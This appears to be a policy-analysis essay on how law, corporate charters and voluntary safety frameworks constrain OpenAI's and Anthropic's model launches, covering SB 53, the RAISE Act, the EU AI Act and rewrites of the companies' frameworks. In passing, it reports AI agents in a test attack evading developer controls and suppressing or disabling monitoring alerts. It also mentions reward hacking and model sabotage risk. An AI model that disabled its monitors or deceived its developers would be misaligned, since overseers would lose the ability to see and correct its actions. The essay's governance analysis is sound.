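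The two states obtained nearly the same promises, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets them out in full. The most important is a clause in the certificate of incorporation of OpenAI's for-profit company. On safety and security issues, it requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

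The company and the nonprofit also had to sign a contract giving the Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could be stronger than the committee's power to halt a release. If every launch needs the committee's approval, members who haven't finished reading the evidence can withhold it, whereas with only a power to object, they must act in time to stop the launch. The right is supposed to match the committee's practice before the restructuring, but the contract and the 2024 board resolution that defined the committee's authority are unpublished. The state should have a copy of the contract, because OpenAI promised to provide one.

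Senior company staff must also be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter. The nonprofit has to give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a significant cut in its own rights over the company, or a move of either organization's headquarters out of California. The state can hire experts to review these plans at the nonprofit's expense. The nonprofit must also warn the state before any material change to the committee's authority. But OpenAI doesn't have to give notice of a launch, so the attorney general might learn of a dangerous release from the news.

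Disputes over OpenAI's agreement with the state go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. It sets no fines, but a judge could presumably order OpenAI to keep a promise. The state also reserved its other rights if OpenAI's statements to it prove untrue. Undoing the restructuring would be drastic, since OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in March 2026 alone.

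The agreement is between the attorney general, on behalf of the people of California, and OpenAI's nonprofit with its subsidiaries. It doesn't give customers, employees or the victims of an accident any right to enforce it. They can complain to the attorney general, who may decide not to act.

### What the state would have to prove

The mission clause turns OpenAI's promise to put safety before money into a legal duty, but a breach would be hard to prove. OpenAI hasn't publicly defined "safety and security". Under the agreement, the phrase includes everything the Safety and Security Committee decides, but this clarifies the term only once the committee has taken up a matter.

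The clause binds directors, but the chief executive or a delegate makes OpenAI's launch decisions. Altman is both chief executive and a director, so a court might have to decide which role he was acting in when he approved a model. If he delegated the decision to an employee who isn't on the board, the clause might not apply until the directors or the committee considered the launch.

Even directors who follow the clause can still consider money. They can't delay a safeguard to please stockholders, but they could argue that revenue pays for research that benefits humanity, or that a careful company has to stay ahead of careless ones. The nonprofit also has a financial interest. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that the nonprofit will receive additional shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and raises the concern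 that this rewards speed. A director could sincerely believe that a richer charity would do more good, and a court would struggle to distinguish that belief from ordinary commercial ambition.

The attorneys general may have a better route through charity law. The nonprofit's directors owe duties to its mission, so in principle a state could act against them if the committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons, or if the nonprofit's directors kept company directors who were undermining the mission. Not For Private Gain asked the states to make the committee record its reasoning when it made each important decision. Keeping this record would take very little effort, and without it a judge would have to reconstruct a decision from emails and memories.

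So far, outsiders can confirm little about whether OpenAI is keeping the agreement. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed 20 commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight more, mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach. It rated the mission clause "potentially noncompliant" because of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The suspicion seems fair, but careless security doesn't prove that directors were thinking about profits.

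### The second director and the annual report

OpenAI met one of the two deadlines that fell in late 2026, for its promise to add a second director who serves only the nonprofit. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led OpenAI's alignment work from 2017 to 2021, to the nonprofit's board and the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano can attend the company's board meetings but can't vote there.

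*OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy review published a year after the agreement, criticizes OpenAI for doing the minimum, noting that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. That is true, but the choice of Christiano has some value, because Christiano has tested frontier models for the US government and can question a technical argument without relying on a summary. Christiano remains a government adviser but has promised to stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in that job, so the committee can't expect inside knowledge of the government's tests.

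The other commitment was to report publicly, at least once a year, on the company's progress toward its mission. The agreement sets no exact date, but a full year had passed since the restructuring by late October. Not For Private Gain had found no report by September, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. If it hasn't, this would be the easiest breach for the state to prove, because a judge wouldn't have to examine anyone's motives. A useful report would list which decisions need the committee's approval and when the committee has used its powers. The agreement requires neither, so OpenAI could comply with a promotional account of its charitable grants.

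### What public benefit corporation law adds

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors ordinarily only have to balance profit with other interests. OpenAI's mission clause replaces that duty only for decisions about safety and security, and Anthropic has no similar clause.

The duty is easy to satisfy. Under Delaware's statute, directors have met it if they were informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgement could have approved their decision. Owning shares doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would also do so at an ordinary company. Anthropic's founders can therefore vote on a launch even though they hold shares worth billions. A board that delayed a launch for another month of tests would almost certainly be safe from a lawsuit, and so would most boards that went ahead.

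Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. At a private company, those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares, which at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion would be worth about $17 billion. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. For Anthropic, that was about 24,000 shares at the offering price of $83. Its public offering therefore made a lawsuit far more practical, but stockholders are an odd choice to protect the public, because many of them bought the shares hoping for faster growth. People harmed by a model can't use this law, although they can still bring an ordinary claim for their injuries.

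Since the offering, Anthropic's investors have also been able to sue if its share filing misled them about something important, which could include its safety practices. Such a suit would compensate them for a fall in the share price but wouldn't stop a launch.

Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's stockholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though stockholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit started with 26% of the shares. If every share carried one vote and the nonprofit opposed a removal, the removal would need about nine-tenths of the remaining votes. The nonprofit can therefore probably protect a cautious director while it keeps a stake of that size and is willing to vote against the removal.

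Ordinary law doesn't guarantee the public much information either. Delaware's statute requires only that public benefit corporations give their stockholders a statement every two years. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, overstates this requirement in Claims Journal (2026) when he describes an annual report to shareholders and the public as a duty of all such companies. OpenAI owes the public a yearly report because the states bargained for one. Ebrahim is right on the larger point that the board decides how to weigh the competing interests.

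Legal scholars have mostly doubted that this freedom changes what boards do. In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021), Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon examined the charters of the most economically significant public benefit corporations and found most of their stated purposes too vague to enforce. Anthropic's purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, has the same weakness, since it would be hard to name a launch that plainly violated it.

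*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), by Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita, examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity buyers under state laws that let directors consider workers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The directors negotiated gains for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but obtained very little for anyone else. Those laws only permitted directors to consider these other groups, whereas Delaware requires public benefit corporations to do so, and selling a company isn't much like launching a model. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that a board will forgo profit simply because the law allows it to.

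### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code

California's Senate Bill 53 applies regardless of a company's legal form. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and regularly summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers. Only the attorney general can seek fines under the law, which Not For Private Gain puts at up to $1 million per violation.

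SB 53 leaves the contents of the framework largely to the company. The company has to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk and decides whether its safeguards are adequate, but the law sets no maximum level of risk. Because the law holds each company to its own framework, a company can break the law by missing one step of a strong framework, even though it could have complied by adopting and following a weak one.

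Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition enacted in 2025 is narrow. It covers catastrophic harm and cases where a stolen or uncontrolled model kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, so it would probably count only under the deception provision. OpenAI could argue that its agents were inside a cyberattack test. The state could answer that the test was meant to measure hacking, not whether the agents would evade OpenAI's own controls.

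*OpenAI Report Card* says that after the attack, OpenAI wrote to California's governor calling for a stronger law with shutdown controls and independent audits. Audits would help most, because the attorney general now has to rely heavily on companies' own reports to detect a breach.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have to publish and follow a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The ban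 was the only part of either law aimed directly at dangerous launches, though it would have been hard to apply because a court would have had to decide what risk was unreasonable.

The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. A company that declines to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, still has to satisfy the Act. Signatories send regulators a report on each model around the time of its release, and have five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

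Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand changes, restrict a model's availability or order its withdrawal from the European market. Neither American law provides for this kind of intervention against a dangerous product, though the Commission could probably intervene only after the launch.

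OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework assigns responsibility for complying with the Code to an Irish subsidiary, whose board oversees systemic risk for European purposes. OpenAI also commits to considering every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This avoids pointless paperwork when one model quickly replaces another, but customers may keep using the older model for much longer than a month.

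| Source of law | Main duty | Who can enforce it | Penalty | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 agreements | Directors consider only the mission on safety; a committee can halt releases | California and Delaware attorneys general | No set fine; court orders | No known ruling |
| Delaware public benefit corporation law | Directors balance profit with other interests | Stockholders with a large enough stake | Court orders or damages | No known case over an AI launch |
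| SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | California attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | No known fine |
| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | New York attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in effect |
| EU AI Act, with its Code | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report incidents | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal from the market | No known fine |

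### Which OpenAI promises SB 53 covers

SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework, which for OpenAI is the Frontier Governance Framework. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company said its Preparedness Framework included practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". OpenAI would not automatically face a fine for failing to follow one of those additional practices.

The promises left out include some of the most important for a launch review. Among them, Not For Private Gain lists the duty to stop development when a model reaches the Critical level and the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI may have broken the spirit of the older document when it kept some training going in August despite strong signs that Astra was Critical, but the newer document has no rule requiring it to stop.

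The Frontier Governance Framework bars OpenAI from deploying a model with unacceptable remaining risk, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. To win a case, the state would probably need to show that OpenAI's own staff had found the risk too high before the launch, or that nobody had assessed it.

The state might argue that the older Preparedness Framework's appendix on deployment decisions is part of the legal framework because the newer document refers to it. OpenAI would presumably answer that it was only giving a reference. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If OpenAI told the public that it had followed the Preparedness Framework when it knew it hadn't, that statement could break the law even if the lapse itself did not.

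A company has a good reason to keep voluntary and enforceable promises in separate documents. If breaking any ambitious promise carried a fine, its lawyers would probably remove such promises, and the public would lose a standard it can at least use to criticise the company. Anthropic made a similar division in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for SB 53 separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy. However, readers can easily mistake a voluntary promise for an enforceable one. Both companies could fix this by marking which promises they accept as legally binding.

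### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misbehaviour that its Preparedness Framework required for a model with that rating.

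Fortune reported on 10 February that OpenAI disputed this. The company said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High cyber ability with the ability to work alone for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the latter ability. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The watchdog seems to have the better reading of the text, because the framework ties the requirement to the High cyber rating. OpenAI's interpretation makes practical sense, since a model that soon gets stuck without help has less opportunity to cause harm by itself. But a company that finds its rule too broad can amend it before launch. If it can instead explain afterwards what it meant, the duty to follow a published framework does little to constrain it.

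No fine, lawsuit or official finding over the release has become public. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the violation as something that "some have claimed". The lack of public action doesn't show that OpenAI complied, because an attorney general can investigate privately or decide that a disputed sentence isn't worth taking to court.

The same complaint would be harder to make today. It depended on the Preparedness Framework being the policy that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow. Three months later, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, which has no equivalent rule about safeguards for models with High cybersecurity capability.

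### An illustration: the fine against the delay

Suppose a company's framework requires six more weeks of testing, and the delay would cost it $500 million. If the company launches anyway and California proves a single violation of SB 53, the maximum fine is $1 million. The six weeks and the $500 million are invented figures.

The delay costs 500 times as much as the fine. Each hour of the six-week delay costs about $496,000, so the fine equals roughly two hours of waiting. If the company thinks it has a one in five chance of being caught and fined, the expected fine is $200,000, or about 24 minutes of delay. New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation would equal about six hours.

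The state might find several violations in one launch, such as a skipped test, a misleading report and a late incident notice. But it would take 500 violations, each fined at the maximum, to match the cost of the delay, so a company that cared only about money would launch without the delay and pay the fines.

The European fine could be much larger. Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 would come to about $67 billion over a year, and 3% of that is $2 billion, four times the $500 million cost of the delay in the illustration. But if the chance of being fined were one in five, the expected fine would be $400 million, and waiting would still be slightly more expensive than breaking the rule. To change that, the Commission would have to make companies think they had at least a one in four chance of receiving the full fine.

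On top of any fine, a finding that a company ignored its own safety policy could drive away customers and help other people sue. OpenAI would also not want to explain such a finding to new investors when it lists its shares. These consequences probably deter companies more than SB 53's fine does, but they depend on the breach becoming public.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

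California relied on much older law when it took OpenAI to court over safety. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in early September. At the end of that month, the California Attorney General's Office served OpenAI with a subpoena (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued on 16 November. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

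Bonta argues that OpenAI deceived the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance, meaning they endanger the community at large (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Boone's report mentions neither SB 53 nor the 2025 agreement, though the case is in the San Francisco court that the agreement names for disputes.

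Those remedies could affect a company far more than a $1 million fine. A court order could require monitoring during tests, which a launch review might never cover. The deception claim could also give legal weight to voluntary promises, because a company that advertises careful safety work can be liable if its description of that work is false, whichever framework the description appears in.

The state still has a lot to prove. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. Public nuisance claims have a mixed record against makers of products such as opioids. Profits may also be hard to calculate, because the attack happened during an internal test and one of the models involved was never meant for sale. The state would have to connect unsafe testing to money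 OpenAI earned elsewhere.

Bonta also relies on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is fair, since a company shouldn't escape liability for a problem by disclosing it. But other developers may conclude that publishing less is legally safer. A judge or legislature could reduce that risk by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a smaller penalty.

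On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Such a demand can cover internal messages that would show why a company decided to launch, though it isn't an accusation.

None of this has yet stopped a release. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, around the time California announced its investigation. Its system card for GPT-6.2 is dated the day after the state sued. Bonta could ask the court for an emergency order against a particular launch, but he would need to know about the danger beforehand and persuade a judge within days.

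## How a company can change or waive its own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own safety framework and can rewrite it. Officials can punish a company for ignoring the policy it has published, but they usually can't stop it from publishing a weaker one. A rule like this binds a company only as far as rewriting it is difficult or damaging. The board might refuse, the press might criticize the change, employees might resign, or the change might take months of internal argument. A rule that would delay a launch by six weeks won't do so if the chief executive can amend it in an afternoon without anyone noticing.

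### Who can amend each framework

Anthropic's board votes on changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, while OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate decides on changes to its Preparedness Framework. California's SB 53 also sets a publication deadline for the frameworks it requires, and OpenAI's framework under that law is its Frontier Governance Framework.

| Framework | Who proposes or reviews a change | Who approves it | When the company must publish it |
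|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | By the day it takes effect, with a list of changes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | No deadline |
| Framework required by SB 53 | Up to the company | Up to the company | Within 30 days of a material change, with a justification |

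None of these rules makes it harder to weaken a framework than to strengthen it. Under SB 53 alone, a company could drop a requirement on 1 June, launch a model on 2 June and explain the change on 1 July.

Anthropic's board has less say over other safety decisions. Executives normally tell the board about a Risk Report only after approving it. They share the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, with the board and the trust, but the policy doesn't require either to approve changes to those goals. The trust can only advise on amendments to the policy itself, although it elects most of the directors who vote on them.

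OpenAI promises the board's safety committee "visibility into processes", but doesn't require anyone to tell directors about an amendment before it takes effect. The approval right the committee gained in 2025 may well cover amendments, but outsiders can't check because the contract is unpublished.

### Changes made just before a rule applies

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, its standard for protecting a model's weights from theft. The standard had excluded only theft by the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. The amendment excluded theft by any sophisticated insider and by any insider a state had compromised. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model that had to meet the standard.

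Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting past a model's filters, and that very few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is plausible, but the company relaxed the standard just before it would have applied, and outsiders can't tell whether the old wording would have delayed the launch.

Anthropic also lengthened the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six after finishing a round three days late in 2024. It said the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of testing well. This is a good reason, and companies need to revise rules that work badly. But the change also shows that a company can respond to a breach by making the rule easier to keep.

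Anthropic amended version 3 of its policy four times between February and July 2026. Some changes tightened the policy, such as giving the trust the power to request outside reviews. Others loosened it. Since July, for example, Anthropic has had to share the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees rather than with all staff with regular clearance.

The July amendment also changed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic no longer counts the threshold as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools make that progress dramatically faster than it would be without them. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, so the new wording may well be better. But it took effect on 8 July, and the August Risk Report assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July, one week later.

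Companies could avoid much of this suspicion by applying a weaker rule only to models whose training starts after they publish it. They could still apply stricter rules immediately.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required stronger sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, as its models' abilities became more dangerous. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In May 2025 Anthropic still said publicly that it would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

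Anthropic's safety policy always allowed the company to relax its own rules in some circumstances, and Williams and Freund trace how those exceptions widened. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the risk from its own models and press the US government to regulate.

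On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause. It argued in version 3.0 that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers would take the lead and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic's second reason for rewriting the policy concerned honesty. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop, which gave it a motive to find that the model hadn't crossed it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he felt that pressure but doesn't think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

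Anthropic dropped one of its safety thresholds just as it was struggling to show that its models were below it. On 10 February, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that it was getting harder to be confident of this. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. The company published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic staff had been discussing a rewrite since early 2025, so the change wasn't a hasty reaction to one model.

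### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in 2025. He thinks the old policy worked when it set a difficult but achievable goal. For example, it led staff across the company to build strong filters against requests for help with weapons, which required teams with other priorities to cooperate.

The next goals, by contrast, seemed to require protecting the weights from the best state-backed hackers, perhaps within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time without stopping development, possibly for years, or slowing it nearly as much. He thought an unreachable goal distorted the company's plans and took attention away from more useful security work.

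He also doubts that a pause by one company would alarm the world into acting. Anthropic added protections to Opus 4 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, but nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. That uncertainty could last a long time, and a company that paused during it might look foolish while its rivals caught up.

This is a strong argument against promising a pause of several years, but a much weaker one against promising to wait a few weeks for a specific safeguard. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and still released what it called the leading model in September. Anthropic didn't pause that summer, which Axios called "a bit of a script flip" for the company with the more cautious reputation.

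Karnofsky also argues that the people who write commitments know little about the future, so they may bind a company to something that turns out to be useless or harmful. That is true, but the executives who decide later face the same uncertainty, and they will also have a product waiting to launch. A company could address both problems by promising a short delay that only the board can end early.

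### Who had relied on the promise

Many people had thought the commitment was firm. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, collects their complaints and some replies from Anthropic staff. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, as Ulysses had his crew bind him. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Hubinger now says he was explaining what the conditions were, not promising that they would never change.

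Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, accuses Anthropic and its staff of using the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who were worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises at a time when governments were more willing to consider harder rules.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded much of this. He said that a lot of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement". He accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment, but asked for evidence that it had made regulation less likely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn".

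The critics are mostly right, I think one can fairly say, about the impression Anthropic gave.

The policy's text included the exceptions, but employees described a firmer commitment and the company didn't correct them. The damage is harder to measure, because few people have said publicly which job they took or which law they stopped supporting as a result. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company to answer for having made the promise.

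Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had broken the rule. He also argues that nobody should call the new promises commitments, since the company has shown that it will drop a commitment when it changes its mind.

The episode gives some idea of the obstacles to such a rewrite and its consequences. Anthropic spent about a year on internal discussion and needed its board's approval. It then faced headlines about abandoning its central safety pledge and lost the trust of some of the people who follow it most closely. Customers and investors don't seem to have minded much, given the company's revenue growth and its record share sale later that year.

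### What replaced the commitment

Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to resist state-backed thieves has moved to its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

The company also publishes the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. The Roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic promises to grade itself on them in public. By April it had met two of them by launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Starting a project is an easy goal to meet, so the projects' results will be a better test.

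Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They would rather have an honest policy than a promise the company wouldn't keep, and they had never thought a pause was likely. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They also suggest commitments Anthropic could have made without giving up much, such as requiring board approval to release models above a certain level of ability.

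The policy's remaining duty to delay is in Appendix A. It depends on competitors, and its two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
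- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make "a significant effort" to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

These promises do not cover what may be the most likely situation, a close race that includes at least one careless company. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals all have highly capable models. If one rival is careless, Anthropic has no duty to wait, even if the other two have excellent safeguards.

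In April, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in other cases and would strongly consider doing so, but every company already has that freedom. The policy's disclosure rules are more useful. If Anthropic considers the risk from the industry high and goes ahead partly because rivals are doing the same, it must publish what it knows about those rivals' safeguards and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation.

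### OpenAI's clause on marginal risk

OpenAI kept its rules on halting but gave itself a way to lower its safeguards. Section 4.3 of the OpenAI framework applies when another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, it may reduce the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

- It judges that the reduction doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
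- It publicly acknowledges the reduction.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's new clause could let it release even a Critical model after a rival has released one. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with the company's earlier promise not to release any model above "medium" risk.

The conditions are sensible, but they allow a large drop in protection. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases a similar model whose filters stop 60%. OpenAI could go down to 65% and still be the more protective of the two. It would then let through seven times as many dangerous requests, 35% instead of 5%. To meet the first condition, it would have to argue that dangerous users could get the same help from the rival. This may be true of a determined attacker who tries every model, but it is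 less likely for someone who only uses ChatGPT. If every company had such a clause, each could lower its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful one.

OpenAI doesn't require its board to approve a reduction, whereas Anthropic requires board approval when it relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it must publicly acknowledge the reduction before the launch. It could also reduce safeguards less visibly, because its Safety Advisory Group already considers rivals' releases when judging whether safeguards are sufficient, and the three conditions don't apply to that judgement.

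### The yearly review and the 2026 rewrite

OpenAI promises to "review and potentially update" the Preparedness Framework at least once a year. Version 2 dates from 15 April 2025, so a review was due by April 2026. OpenAI could have kept this promise without changing the framework or announcing the review.

On 18 August 2026, four months after that date, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. It did not say when it would finish the rewrite. Two weeks later, it classed Astra as Critical.

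OpenAI has good reasons to rewrite the framework. The 2025 version says little about accidents during testing, which became the most urgent problem of the summer. But OpenAI could also use the rewrite to drop the rule about halting at the Critical level, which it had just found inconvenient. Readers will need to compare the two versions line by line, since OpenAI doesn't promise a full list of changes.

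### Two companies deciding whether to wait

An example shows why companies make promises that depend on what their rivals do. Two companies each have a model that needs more safety work, and each must decide whether to delay or launch early. The numbers are invented and represent how good each result is for a company, counting both profit and safety.

| | Company B delays | Company B launches early |
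|---|---|---|
| Company A delays | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
| Company A launches early | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If company B waits, company A gets 10 by launching early and 8 by waiting. If B launches early, A gets 5 by launching early and 3 by waiting. A does better by 2 if it launches early, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both launch early and get 5 each, although they would have got 8 each if both had waited.

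Now suppose launching early carries a penalty of 3. If B waits, A gets 7 by launching early and 8 by waiting. If B launches early, A gets 2 by launching early and 3 by waiting. Waiting is better for A in both cases, as it is with any penalty above 2.

A penalty of 1 is too small to deter early launches. A company still gets more by launching early than by waiting, 9 instead of 8 if the other company waits and 4 instead of 3 if the other launches early. So both launch early and end up with 4 each after the penalty, which is less than they would have had without it.

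A company's own policy can deter it from skipping a safety review, because breaking the policy would lose it some trust. But if the company loses little by rewriting the policy, the deterrent is weak, however strict the wording. Small statutory fines have the same weakness.

A promise to wait only if the rival waits can also work, provided each company can see what the other is doing. Suppose B will wait unless it discovers in time that A is about to launch early. If B discovers this with probability q, then A gets 5 with probability q and 10 otherwise, or 10 − 5q on average. Waiting gives A 8, so A will wait only if q is above 0.4. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the situations in Appendix A apply, so its conditional promises may have little effect.

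Karnofsky doubts that the real race looks like this example, because some companies close behind the leaders would welcome a rival's pause but wouldn't want to join it. Suppose B is behind and gets only 4 if both companies wait, since waiting would keep it in second place. B would then refuse an agreement to wait, because an open race gives it 5. Only an outside penalty above 6, the gain from launching early while A waits, could make it wait.

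### The proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that the leading AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The companies would revise the limits over time, and each company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing a limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

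This resembles the commitment Anthropic dropped in February, but it would apply to rivals too. It could therefore answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, if the companies could agree on how to measure their models.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gives each a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Perplexity is easy to calculate and is a single number, so it leaves less room for the judgement that makes capability thresholds hard to enforce.

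Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. For example, a company near the limit could adjust a model so that it predicts ordinary text worse but works just as well for customers.

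Kaplan also warned that the measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. That could work against the purpose of a safety agreement, because OpenAI's August announcement had listed reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted, among the risks that grow more serious as models improve.

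Shared limits could still work despite these strong objections to perplexity as the only measure. The companies could also test for hacking or research ability and count the computing power used in training, so that a company would have to game several measures at once. They would still need an outsider to check the figures, and a penalty large enough that no company would gain by leaving the agreement just before a big launch.

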